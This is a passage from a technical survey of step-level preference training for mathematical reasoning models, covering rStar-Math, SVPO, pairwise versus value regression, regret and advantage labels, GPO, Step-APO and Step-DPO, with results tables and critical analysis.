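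Two things can restore part of the scale. First, a pair can branch early. Any two partial solutions to one problem share some prefix, if only the problem itself, and a trainer can treat everything after the branching point as one long step. Such pairs compare distant branches directly. Second, many reward models end in a function that keeps the score between −1 and 1. The preferred step can then lead by at most 2, so the loss cannot fall below $\log(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.127$. If the labels never vary, the loss is lowest when every preferred step scores 1 and every dispreferred step scores −1, so $b(h)$ is no longer arbitrary. But such scores no longer express how much better one step is than another, and a real network only approaches this optimum.

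### Turning search values into pairs

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this loss in *rStar-Math* to train what they call a process preference model. Their pairs come from a tree search that tries many continuations of each problem and scores each solution 1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The value of a step is the average score of the solutions that pass through it.

Guan and colleagues argue that these values are too imprecise to train the reward model to predict them. Their search makes 16 attempts per problem by default and considers up to eight candidates for each step. If the attempts are spread evenly across eight first steps, each step gets two, and if final results alone determine its value, that value can only be −1, 0 or 1. Ranking one correct step above another on such evidence is guesswork, and they note that even expert annotators struggle to rank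 correct steps consistently. They do trust the values to separate good steps from bad ones.

So they use the values only to choose pairs. At each prefix they take the two candidates with the highest values and the two with the lowest, and require that the high ones lead to a correct final answer and the low ones to an incorrect one. Matching each high step $a_{w_i}$ with each low step $a_{l_j}$ gives four pairs, and the loss is their average:

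$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(h,a_{w_i}) - r_\phi(h,a_{l_j})\big).$$

When a prefix has eight candidates, the middle four drop out. So do problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong.

Sibling pairs are scarce at the last step of a solution, because two solutions that are identical up to that point rarely end in different answers. For that step, Guan and colleagues instead pair the two correct solutions that have the highest average values with the two incorrect solutions that have the lowest. These complete solutions only have to share the problem, so comparing them still cancels out the problem's difficulty but not the quality of the earlier steps. They present this as a practical relaxation, but it also trains a comparison that their system depends on at test time, when the program finishes several solutions in different branches and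 submits the one with the highest score.

### Pairs against regression in one system

To test the choice of loss, Guan and colleagues trained a second step-level model with the same architecture to predict the search values, using squared error as the loss. They trained a third model on pairs of complete solutions, and it scored only complete solutions. The step-level models guided a search, while the whole-solution model picked the best of several finished answers. Every test used the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

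| Benchmark | Whole-solution model | Step model, regression | Step model, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 55.5 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

The pairwise step model scores higher on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The widest lead, on AIME, is one problem out of 30, and the lead on MATH is six problems out of 500. The agreement across benchmarks is weaker evidence than seven independent comparisons would be, because every result compares the same two trained models. Retraining both models could shift all seven results together.

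The two step models also learned from different steps. The regression model was trained to predict a value for every step of its training solutions, including steps of middling value, whereas the pairs contain only steps with very high or very low values. Some of the gain may therefore come from discarding ambiguous steps. A classifier trained to label the same extreme steps as good or bad would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

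Switching from whole-solution scores to step scores raised accuracy more than changing the loss did. On Olympiad Bench, accuracy was 7.8 points higher with the step-level regression model than with the whole-solution model, and training on pairs added another 2.4. But the first increase reflects two changes, because the regression model also guided a search and the whole-solution model did not.

Poor search values also harm a reward model trained on pairs. Guan and colleagues repeated the cycle of search and training four times. They judged the values from the first round unreliable because their 236-billion-parameter policy needed so much compute that they limited the search to eight attempts per problem. With the policy held fixed, accuracy on MATH was 75.2% with the reward model from that round and 84.1% with the one from the second round, which used 16 attempts per problem by a smaller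 policy. That improvement is about seven times the gap between the two losses.

The scores carried over to other policies. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On their own, the fine-tuned models solved 68.0–78.4% of MATH. With search guided by the same pairwise reward model, the range narrowed to 85.4–89.4%. They conclude that the reward model limits performance once the policy is reasonably strong. Part of the narrowing may reflect how little room for improvement is left near the top of the benchmark. All four policies had also trained on solutions from the same search trees, so the experiment doesn't test the reward model on unfamiliar styles of reasoning.

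### Siblings and cousins

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that clearly show the missing common scale. Its method, SVPO, gives one network two outputs. The network acts as a policy by predicting the next token as usual, and an extra linear layer gives the partial solution a value between −1 and 1.

Write $d_\pi$ for the preferred step's lead in implicit reward and $d_v$ for its lead in value. The loss for one pair has three parts:

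$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d_\pi) \;+\; \max(0,\, \gamma - d_v) \;+\; \big(d_\pi - \text{sg}[d_v]\big)^2.$$

The first part is step-level DPO. The second is a margin loss that trains the value output. It penalises any lead smaller than $\gamma$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5, and is zero once the lead reaches $\gamma$. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, it depends only on the difference between the two continuations' scores. The third part trains the policy's lead to match the value output's lead. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats $d_v$ as a fixed number in this part.

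The third part gives DPO a finite target, which it lacks when labels never vary. The value lead cannot exceed 2. With Chen and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 2 in implicit reward corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 20, which means the odds have grown by a factor of about 485 million. This ceiling can hardly matter in practice, although smaller value leads set lower targets. They give this part a weight of only 0.001, but removing it still lowered the policy's accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks.

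Alongside these three parts, training keeps two terms from an earlier stage. One trains the model to imitate correct solutions. The other is a squared-error regression of the value output on the search values, separate from the squared error in the third part above. To measure the contributions of the regression and the margin loss, Chen and colleagues removed each in turn and used the resulting value output in a step-level beam search. This search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions (the beam width), samples five next steps for each by default, and retains the best of all the candidates.

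With a width of 1, all the candidates are *siblings*, which follow the same prefix. With a width of 3, the program also has to compare *cousins*, which are equally deep in the tree but follow different prefixes. Each cell gives the accuracy at width 1, then at width 3.

| Terms that train the value output | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and margin loss | 85.9 → 86.5 | 64.4 → 67.2 | 54.6 → 55.3 | 36.8 → 40.8 |
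| Regression only | 85.4 → 85.2 | 62.5 → 63.7 | 49.6 → 52.2 | 34.9 → 37.5 |
| Margin loss only | 83.8 → 82.1 | 60.5 → 56.7 | 52.2 → 45.7 | 30.8 → 28.6 |

A wider beam should improve accuracy because it keeps more candidates. It did so on all four benchmarks when training used both the margin loss and regression, but with the margin loss alone it lowered accuracy on all four, by 1.7 to 6.5 points. Chen and colleagues explain that preferences describe only local relations, whereas regression places every node of the tree on one scale, so a value output trained without regression may be unable to rank cousin nodes.

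The explanation fits the pattern, but their training data complicate it. Besides sibling pairs, the program also compared each preferred step with a dispreferred cousin and with a wrong finished solution from another depth. The margin loss therefore included comparisons between branches, but they did not supply a usable scale. There may have been too few of them, but the way the program chose them may matter more. The preferred step always had a correct solution somewhere below it in the tree, and the dispreferred one never did. No pair therefore ranked two promising partial solutions from different branches, although the search values do rank them. Beam search must often make such comparisons once it has dropped the obvious failures.

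Regression also helped where no cousins were involved. At width 1, the value output trained by regression alone beat the one trained by the margin loss alone on three of four benchmarks. Guan and colleagues found the opposite order. The two systems differ in the pairwise loss, in whether the reward model shares a network with the policy, and in how many problems they trained on (15,000 against 747,000), so the disagreement has several possible causes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, combining regression with the margin loss beat using either alone at both widths. The combination takes little extra work when the pairs come from search values, because those values are already available.

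A large margin $\gamma$ pushed the values towards −1 or 1, which made candidates harder to tell apart, and a margin of zero also reduced accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two values widens, so with a bounded output it also pushes them towards the extremes. Guan and colleagues' results show that search can still work despite this.

### Can the policy serve as its own reward model?

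A policy trained with DPO already assigns every step an implicit reward. Chen and colleagues compared this reward with the score from a separate output. They drew 200 questions from each of the GSM8K and MATH test sets, built 10,633 pairs by tree search, and counted how often each score ranked the preferred step higher.

The implicit reward ranked steps very accurately on the training pairs but poorly on the new ones, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it overfits easily. A value output trained on preferences alone also fitted the training pairs closely, but it ranked the new ones more accurately than the implicit reward did. Both scores come from the same network and were trained on the same pairs, so the difference is probably due to how each is computed. The implicit reward adds up changes in log-probability over every token of a step. Training can therefore widen the gap between the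 preferred and rejected steps by making the preferred step's exact wording more likely, which does little to help rank new steps that are worded differently. The value output is computed from a single summary of the partial solution at the last token of the step.

This result comes from one training recipe, but it is a reason to be cautious about any search in which a DPO-trained policy grades its own steps. It also means that a low DPO loss on the training pairs is poor evidence that the model can recognise a good step elsewhere.

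### When are differences easier to learn than levels?

The conflict between these experiments is not unusual. Christiano and colleagues found that neither preferences nor regression on returns consistently worked better in reward-learning tests on Atari games. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study when pairs provably help even though numerical rewards are available. Their analysis covers any setting with several actions per context. In step-level training, the context is a prefix and the actions are candidate steps.

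Let $q$ and $q'$ be the noisy rewards observed for steps $a$ and $a'$ after the same prefix, and let $f$ be the scoring function to learn. *Value regression* minimises the average of

$$\big(f(h,a) - q\big)^2,$$

and *value-difference regression* minimises the average of

$$\big(f(h,a) - f(h,a') - (q - q')\big)^2.$$

The second loss compares steps in pairs but keeps the size of the difference, which a preferred/dispreferred label throws away.

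The main assumption is that the true average reward is a sum, $f^*(h,a) + b^*(h)$, and that the model can represent the step part $f^*$. The prefix part $b^*$ can be arbitrarily complicated. Any reward can be written as such a sum by taking $b^*$ to be the average over the steps at each prefix, so the assumption is restrictive only because it requires the remainder $f^*$ to be simple enough to learn.

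This assumption is doubtful in places for chances of success in mathematics, because they cannot go below zero or above one. After a prefix with a 50% chance of success, a bad step can lower the chance by up to 50 percentage points, but after a prefix with a 2% chance it can lower it by only two. The size of the step part then depends on difficulty, and subtracting one value from another does not remove that dependence. High/low pairs avoid this problem because they record only the order. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the assumption holds for language models.

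Their first result concerns a finite set of possible scoring functions. A small example shows why differences can help. Suppose two steps have true values 0.9 and 0.7, and the learner can choose only between two functions:

| | Better step | Worse step | Average squared error | Squared error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.9 | 0.7 | | |
| Function A | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
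| Function B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Value regression chooses B, which has the right level and the wrong order. Value-difference regression chooses A, which always picks the better step.

Lee and colleagues turn this into limits on the error. Suppose the data contain $n$ prefixes with $m$ steps each. Let $B$ be the largest score that any function in the set can give, $R$ a bound on the rewards and $s^2$ a bound on the variance of the noise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest average squared error that any function in the set can achieve, and let $L$ be a factor that grows with the logarithm of the size of the set. Leaving out constants, the limits are

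$$\text{value regression:}\quad 2\varepsilon + L\left(\frac{B^2 + BR}{n} + \frac{s^2}{nm}\right),$$

$$\text{value-difference regression:}\quad L\left(\frac{B^2}{n} + \frac{s^2 + BR}{nm}\right).$$

Both limits apply to the error that remains after subtracting each prefix's average, which is the error that affects a choice between steps. The difference loss avoids the term $2\varepsilon$, which does not shrink with more data. It also divides $BR$ by the total number of steps instead of the number of prefixes, which makes that term eight times smaller when each prefix has eight steps. The term $B^2/n$ appears in both limits because more steps at old prefixes do not replace new prefixes.

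Because comparing upper limits does not prove that one method does worse than the other, Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression, with high probability, keeps choosing inferior actions. In the same case, the probability that value-difference regression chooses without any loss approaches one exponentially fast as the number of contexts grows.

For linear scoring functions, which multiply a fixed list of features by learned weights, neither value regression nor value-difference regression is always more accurate. Taking differences still removes the bias that $b^*$ causes, but it also discards information about levels. One of the paper's examples has a single context and an action $A$ that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The reward is an unknown weight times the feature $1 + A$. Value regression can use every observation to estimate the weight, while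 value-difference regression learns only from pairs in which the two actions differ, which is about 2% of pairs when $p = 0.01$. Value regression can therefore be more accurate when $b^*$ is zero or small.

A simulation with 200 contexts and eight actions each shows how large the two effects can be, measured by regret, the average reward lost by not choosing the best action. In one setting, the actions that revealed the important comparison made up only 2% of the samples. Without a prefix part, value regression had lower regret by 0.004. Value-difference regression overtook it as the prefix part grew, and had lower regret by 0.25 at the largest size tested. Using differences therefore carried little risk as long as the informative comparisons occurred at all. When they never occurred, value regression had lower regret by 0.84 without a prefix part. The counterpart in mathematics would be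 a policy whose candidate steps all contain the same misconception, so that no pair of siblings can expose it.

### Tests with language models

Lee and colleagues also compared the two losses on real text. They generated 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, graded the replies with existing reward models, and trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of them. With 64 or more graded replies per prompt, the difference loss had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512 replies, it reduced regret by between 9.7% and 24.0%. However, these were complete replies, not steps, and there were far more per prompt than there were candidates per step in the mathematical searches, where Guan and colleagues used eight by default and Chen and colleagues used five. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pairs have a similar advantage with so few candidates.

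Their last experiment returns to mathematics and to search. It uses 1,000 competition problems, 800 from the AMC 12 and 200 from AIME, with step values from eight search attempts. The language model that represents each step stays frozen, and only a small scoring layer on top of it learns. One version regresses on the values, and the other learns from high/low pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, following Guan and colleagues. Both learn from exactly the same steps, which removes the doubt about discarded middling steps in the earlier comparison. Each scoring layer then guided a small search on 100 test problems:

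| Scoring layer | Regression on values | High/low pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 16% |
| Small neural network | 10% | 13% |

Training on pairs solved one more problem than regression in the first row and three more in the second. With 100 problems and accuracy near 15%, the standard error of each figure is about 3.6 points, and Lee and colleagues ran each search with only one random seed. Their theory also doesn't apply to this experiment, because it covers squared differences and not the Bradley-Terry loss. The linear layer scored higher than the neural network under both losses, by five points with regression and three with pairs, so the design of the scoring layer mattered at least as much here as the choice between pairs and values.

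## Does a preference between steps measure correctness or the chance of success?

Lai and colleagues prefer a step because it is correct, whereas Guan and colleagues base the preference on whether solutions that pass through the step tend to succeed. Both kinds of label go into the same sort of loss, which depends only on which step is preferred. When the two labels differ for the same pair, they train the model towards different behaviour.

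### Validity, chance of success and regret

A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Validity depends only on the text, so a judge can check it without knowing which model will write the rest of the solution.

The *chance of success* does depend on who writes the rest. Let $\mu$ be the finisher, the policy that completes the answer after the step, and let the final result $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The action value

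$$Q^\mu(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid h,a)}\big[R(h,a,y)\big]$$

is then the probability that the finisher reaches the right answer. Reading the step does not reveal this number, so a program has to estimate it, usually by letting the finisher complete the solution several times.

*Regret* evaluates a step with the best possible policy as the finisher. Let $V^*(h)$ be the expected result when that policy continues from the prefix $h$, and $Q^*(h,a)$ the expected result when it takes over after step $a$. The regret of the step is $V^*(h) - Q^*(h,a)$, which is zero if the best policy could have taken that step and positive otherwise.

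Papers often define labels by the advantage instead of the action value. For two steps after one prefix this makes no difference, because the average $V^\mu(h)$ cancels:

$$A^\mu(h,a_w) - A^\mu(h,a_l) = \big(Q^\mu(h,a_w) - V^\mu(h)\big) - \big(Q^\mu(h,a_l) - V^\mu(h)\big) = Q^\mu(h,a_w) - Q^\mu(h,a_l).$$

Regret subtracts the action value from a number that is also the same for both steps. The choice that matters is therefore the finisher.

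Labels for correctness and for chance of success can rank two steps in opposite orders, as in this invented example. The problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 31, which gives 496. One candidate step is to add the numbers one at a time. This is valid but leaves 30 additions, and a model that gets each one right 98% of the time, without checking, succeeds with probability $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. The other candidate uses the formula $31 \times 32 / 2 = 31 \times 16$ but gives the product as 486. If the model checks the product in two thirds of its continuations and reaches the right answer in 90% of those, its chance of success is 0.60.

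| Meaning of the label | Adding one at a time | Formula with a slip | Preferred step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | valid | invalid | adding one at a time |
| Chance of success, current model finishing | 0.55 | 0.60 | formula with a slip |
| Chance of success, stronger model finishing | 0.97 | 0.90 | adding one at a time |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | neither |

The stronger model in the third row gets each addition right 99.9% of the time and corrects the slip in 90% of its continuations. These rates reverse the label, although neither step has changed.

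The tie in the last row occurs in other problems too. A model that still has room to write can retract any mistake, so the best policy recovers from every step. Regret differs between steps only when something limits that policy, such as a maximum length, a penalty per token or, for an agent, an irreversible action.

The first two labels each have some justification. The current model succeeds five percentage points more often after the slip, so training on validity here would slightly lower its accuracy in the short run. But the label based on success rate teaches the model to write a false line because the model is good at catching that kind of error, and this label becomes outdated as soon as the model learns to add reliably.

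Judges may also combine several criteria. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, note that a rule such as "prefer whichever is better on two of three features" can produce a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No single score can reproduce such preferences, whatever it measures.

### When an advantage passes for a reward

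The short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to raters end in the middle of a task, as steps do. The usual assumption is that a rater adds up the reward earned within each clip, its *partial return*, and tends to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume instead that raters prefer the clip with less total regret. With $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, which is regret with its sign reversed, their model is

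$$p(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} A^*(h,a) - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} A^*(h,a)\Big).$$

In a task where every move has a reward of −1, a clip of two moves straight towards the goal and a clip of two moves straight away from it both have a partial return of −2, so under the usual assumption a rater is indifferent between them. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because the second clip leaves the agent four moves further from the goal than the first. Knox and colleagues use an example with the same numbers and expect most readers to prefer the clip with zero regret. They also cite their own earlier finding that the regret model fits a set of human preferences better than the partial-return model does.

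The two models are equivalent when both items start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events outside the policy's control. Complete answers to one problem meet these conditions, so the choice of model makes no difference when training on whole answers. Unfinished steps don't meet them because they stop before the end of the task. If only the final answer earns a reward, every earlier step has a partial return of zero, and the partial-return model predicts an even split for every pair of these steps. A trainer can avoid this by rewarding each valid step, but doing so already treats the label as a measure of validity.

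If preferences follow regret, a model trained on them learns an advantage function, even when its designers call the output a reward. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward is harmless, because the best step at every prefix scores zero and all others score below zero. A policy that maximises the total score therefore takes the best step every time.

Learned scores are not exact, and preferences don't determine their overall level. If training happens to add 0.2 to every step's score, the total for a 15-step solution rises by 1.0 more than the total for a 10-step solution. Reinforcement learning on the total would then reward unnecessary steps.

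Knox and colleagues observed a similar effect in 90 small gridworlds with artificial preferences generated from regret. They compared taking the action with the highest learned score in each state with treating the scores as rewards to accumulate. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the agent could gain by looping and whether the best policy ends the task. Adding examples in which a finished task continues with zero reward moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but did not remove the error.

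### DPO as a token-level value function

DPO has no separate reward model, but the same question applies to its implicit reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO for a policy that chooses one token at a time and pays the KL penalty at each choice. The derivation works for steps of any size. If $V^*$ now stands for the best achievable result after subtracting the penalty, and $(h,a)$ for the prefix extended by the step, the optimal policy satisfies

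$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)} = r(h,a) + V^*(h,a) - V^*(h).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage. When we sum it over a complete answer, the intermediate values cancel and only the total reward and $V^*$ of the problem remain. This is why DPO on complete answers works with ordinary rewards, and why Rafailov and colleagues state their result for comparisons that start in the same state and run to the end.

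A single-step pair ends before the full solution does, so the formula still includes the value of what follows. The step-level DPO loss is correct if a judge's preferences depend on the optimal advantage, but if they depend on the step's own reward $r(h,a)$, the loss is missing the correction $V^*(h,a_w) - V^*(h,a_l)$. Under the optimal-advantage interpretation, step-level DPO is the regret model of Knox and colleagues with a KL penalty added to the definition of "best".

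The penalty changes the answer to the adding problem. When the final result is simply right or wrong, and $p$ is the reference model's chance of success after the step, the value has an explicit form:

$$V^*(h,a) = \beta\log\big(1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.4$ this gives 0.787 for adding one at a time and 0.817 for the formula with the slip. The best policy under the penalty still favours the step with the slip, because becoming reliable at addition would take it further from the reference model. Since this value always rises with $p$, regret under the penalty breaks the tie that unrestricted regret leaves, but it ranks steps by the reference model's chance of success rather than by whether they are valid.

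Rafailov and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO can learn which tokens deserve credit from preferences between complete answers. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward changed mainly at the tokens containing these two errors. The evidence consists of a few hand-picked examples, which they describe as qualitative and in need of larger tests.

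The theory behind the claim shows only that any language model's log-ratios are the optimal advantages for *some* reward function, which is equally true of a badly trained model. It takes preference data to bring that function close to the intended one. Unlimited comparisons that followed the Bradley-Terry formula and covered all answers would completely determine the policy, and therefore the credit due to every token. On this account, whole-answer labels could eventually provide everything that step-level labels do, but training on step-level labels would take fewer examples, and in mathematics the saving could be large.

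### Branching at the critical step

*GPO* uses advantages to decide where two solutions should branch. The method splits a solution into steps and estimates the chance of success after each one from four completions by the model. The critical step is the one with the highest advantage, meaning the largest rise in this chance. The model then writes two new continuations from that point, one that succeeds and one that fails, and DPO trains on the pair.

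Both continuations keep the critical step and differ only after it. The label therefore compares two complete endings, and the advantage is used only to choose the prefix. Estimates from four completions are also noisy. A step that leaves the chance of success at 50% still has a 14% probability of appearing to raise it by 50 points or more, and the search picks the step with the largest apparent gain from as many as 15.

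The choice nevertheless carried useful information. With the same base model of 7 billion parameters, critical-step training beat the standard version of all five training algorithms on all seven benchmarks, averaged over three runs. On 500 problems from MATH, it raised DPO from 82.4% to 86.8% and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, from 79.6% to 87.8%. In a control experiment, PPO restarted from a randomly chosen step and reached only 79.9%, so restarting mid-solution explains almost none of the gain. Finding the critical steps made PPO training take about 1.9 times as long.

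*GPO* also describes a survey in which 50 students read five failed solutions and picked the most critical of four steps in each. On average, 66% chose the same step as the method, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The agreement is hard to interpret because a person may look for where a solution goes wrong, while the method selects the step that helped most.

One of the five problems shows how a step can contain an error and still raise the chance of success. In the problem, a week ago was September 1st, 2021, and the task is to find the date 24 hours from now, which is September 9th. In its second step, the model works out that today is September 8th, but then switches to counting from September 1st. The method marks this step as critical because, in its simulations, only continuations from there reached the right answer. Although the step ends in a misreading, it also contains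 the date needed to solve the problem. A judge of validity would probably reject the step, while a label based on advantage would favour it.

### What the advantage theorem requires

*GPO*'s theorem linking step-level DPO to advantage-weighted imitation applies to a "conceptual variant" that compares two versions of the same step after one prefix, not to the algorithm that produced these results. The proof assumes that labels vary with the size of the advantage and that advantages are exact, measured with the reference model generating the remaining steps. It also assumes that the policy can match its ideal distribution at every prefix separately, which a network with shared parameters can do only approximately.

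In the theorem, "optimal" refers to the minimum of the DPO loss, which depends on advantages measured on the model before training. So none of these conditions guarantees that the resulting policy is the best one.

### Step-APO

Step-APO, the method by which *CPL* restores the size of an advantage to the loss, takes values between −1 and 1 from a tree search and trains with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta g - \Delta V\big), \qquad \Delta V = V(h,a_w) - V(h,a_l),$$

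where $g$ is the log-ratio gap from step-level DPO and $\Delta V$ is the difference in advantage between the two steps. The offset raises the factor in the gradient from $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$ to $\beta\,\sigma(\Delta V - \beta g)$. At the start of training, this factor is $0.50\beta$ for two steps of equal value, $0.67\beta$ for a difference of 0.7 and $0.88\beta$ for the maximum difference of 2. As the gap widens, a pair with a difference of 0.7 comes to count about twice as much as it would in DPO, and one with a difference of 2 about seven times as much.

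The steps in *CPL* are mostly lines of a plan, such as a decision about which theorem to use, and the full solution comes only at the end. These steps are hard to label by validity because a plan is seldom true or false, though it can be promising or hopeless. The search program labels plan steps with positive values as preferred over siblings with negative ones.

The derivation of the loss doesn't match these labels. It starts from a Bradley-Terry model of the step's own reward $r(h,a)$, then applies the formula of Rafailov and colleagues, which introduces the offset. But the paper also equates the difference in advantage with $\Delta V$, which is correct only if both steps earn the same reward. In that case, the assumed model predicts that each step is preferred half the time. The labels depend instead on the values, and plain step-level DPO already has the right form for such labels. It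 is better to regard the offset as a margin that gives pairs with a large $\Delta V$ more weight in training. Like plain DPO with fixed labels, it sets no finite target for the gap.

Using it as a margin seems to help. The table shows percent accuracy after one round of training on the same search data. HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks, and GPQA contains 198 difficult science questions.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA |
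|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 36.3 | 63.8 | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| Then whole-answer DPO | 37.7 | 69.3 | 43.9 | 24.2 |
| Then step-level DPO | 37.9 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 25.3 |
| Then Step-APO | 40.6 | 71.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |

The lead over step-level DPO on MATH is more than 130 of 5,000 problems. On HumanEval and GPQA it is 10 and 12 problems, which is much weaker evidence. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the advantage estimates. The average difference between paired plan steps was 0.6 to 0.8, and the researchers scaled the difference for final solutions down from 2 to 0.6, so typical pairs received nearly the same offset. The comparison doesn't include training with a constant offset of 0.7, which would show whether the estimates matter.

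### One round of improvement

Labels based on the current model's chance of success do come with a guarantee. The *performance difference lemma*, which *GPO* uses in its proofs, expresses the gain of a new policy $\pi$ over the reference model as a sum of the reference model's advantages:

$$V^{\pi}(x) - V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x) = \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{h_i\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid h_i)\,A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(h_i,a)\Big].$$

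Here $h_i$ is the prefix before step $i$. Under the reference model, the inner sum is zero by definition. A policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{A/\beta}$ moves probability towards steps with higher advantages, so the sum cannot be negative at any prefix. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the reference model, assuming exact values and successful training at all the prefixes that the *new* policy reaches.

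The guarantee covers improvement over the reference model only. Suppose a problem has a routine approach that succeeds 55% of the time and an ambitious one that always succeeds if the next step is a certain key idea and otherwise always fails. The model chooses each approach half the time and finds the key idea in 30% of its attempts. The labels then favour the routine approach, 0.55 to 0.30. In the same round, other pairs teach the model to use the key idea once it has chosen the ambitious approach. With $\beta = 0.4$ and ideal training, two rounds have this effect:

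| | Success after the routine approach | Success after the ambitious approach | Probability of choosing the ambitious approach | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| After round 1 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| After round 2 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The first round improves the model but also steers it away from the ambitious approach, which the best policy would always take. Only fresh estimates from the improved model reverse the label. If long training on fixed labels had pushed the probability of the ambitious approach close to zero in round 1, the model would hardly ever have sampled it again, and there would have been no pair to correct the mistake.

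A regret label would favour the ambitious approach from the beginning, but it requires the best policy to complete the solutions. A stronger model can complete them instead, but then the guarantee no longer holds. If that model always finds the key idea, its labels also favour the ambitious approach from the beginning. A student that learns this preference without learning the key idea sees its success rate drop from 43% to 30%.

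*GPO* bounds how far its reinforcement learning version falls short of the best policy over repeated rounds of training. The printed bound on the average shortfall grows with the number of rounds, which makes it uninformative, because the shortfall can never exceed the maximum reward. The appendix proof instead bounds the total shortfall. Dividing that bound by the number of rounds leaves one term that shrinks as training continues and another that does not. The second term depends on the number of completions per round and on how often the training data contain the steps the best policy would take, which is the weakness the ambitious approach illustrates.

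Experiments with repeated rounds are consistent with this account but don't isolate its effect. In *CPL*, a second round of search with the improved models raised accuracy from 40.6% to 41.6% on MATH and from 71.1% to 73.8% on GSM8K. The researchers restarted training from the base model, so the weights didn't carry over any harmful behaviors from round 1, although the new search data could still contain them. They also increased the number of questions from 5,000 to 15,000, so we can't attribute the gain to the fresher values alone.

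## How are pairs built from a model's own errors?

A model's wrong answers are a natural source of step-level pairs. Each already contains a prefix the model wrote and the mistake it made next, so only the better continuation is missing. Lai and colleagues built the Step-DPO dataset this way in mid-2024, and later researchers have reused both the method and the data.

### The Step-DPO pipeline

Lai and colleagues start with math problems that have reference answers. The model solves each problem in numbered steps, and a program keeps the solutions with a wrong final answer. A person or OpenAI's GPT-4 model then reads each of these solutions from the start to find the first wrong step. The steps before it become the prefix, and the wrong step becomes the dispreferred continuation.

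The model writes several new continuations of the same prefix. The program keeps those that reach the reference answer and uses the first step of one of them as the preferred step. A faulty step can still lead to a right answer, so a person or GPT-4 can also check the new step and discard the pair if the step is wrong. This process produced the pair for the congruence problem in the first section.

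The judge has to find errors but does not have to write any mathematics. The preferred step looks valid to the judge and led to a correct answer at least once, while the dispreferred step looks invalid to the judge and led to a wrong answer.

Because the model writes its own corrections, it can supply a pair only where it sometimes succeeds. A model with a 2% chance of success from a given prefix needs about 34 attempts for an even chance of at least one right answer, and a model that lacks the necessary idea never produces a preferred step. The dataset is therefore skewed towards errors the model can already avoid some of the time.

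Lai and colleagues collected 374,000 solutions with correct final answers to problems from MetaMath and MMIQC, two augmented problem collections. They used 299,000 of these for supervised training and the rest, along with some algebra problems from AQuA, to make about 10,000 pairs. Training a large model on these pairs for four passes, in batches of 128, takes only about 310 updates.

### Gains on 2024 models

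The table gives accuracy in percent for the six models that Lai and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, before and after Step-DPO.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 52.9 → 54.1 | 86.7 → 86.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 → 55.8 | 88.2 → 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 54.9 → 56.9 | 90.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2-57B | 54.6 → 56.5 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9 → 59.5 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 → 64.7 | 92.9 → 93.9 |

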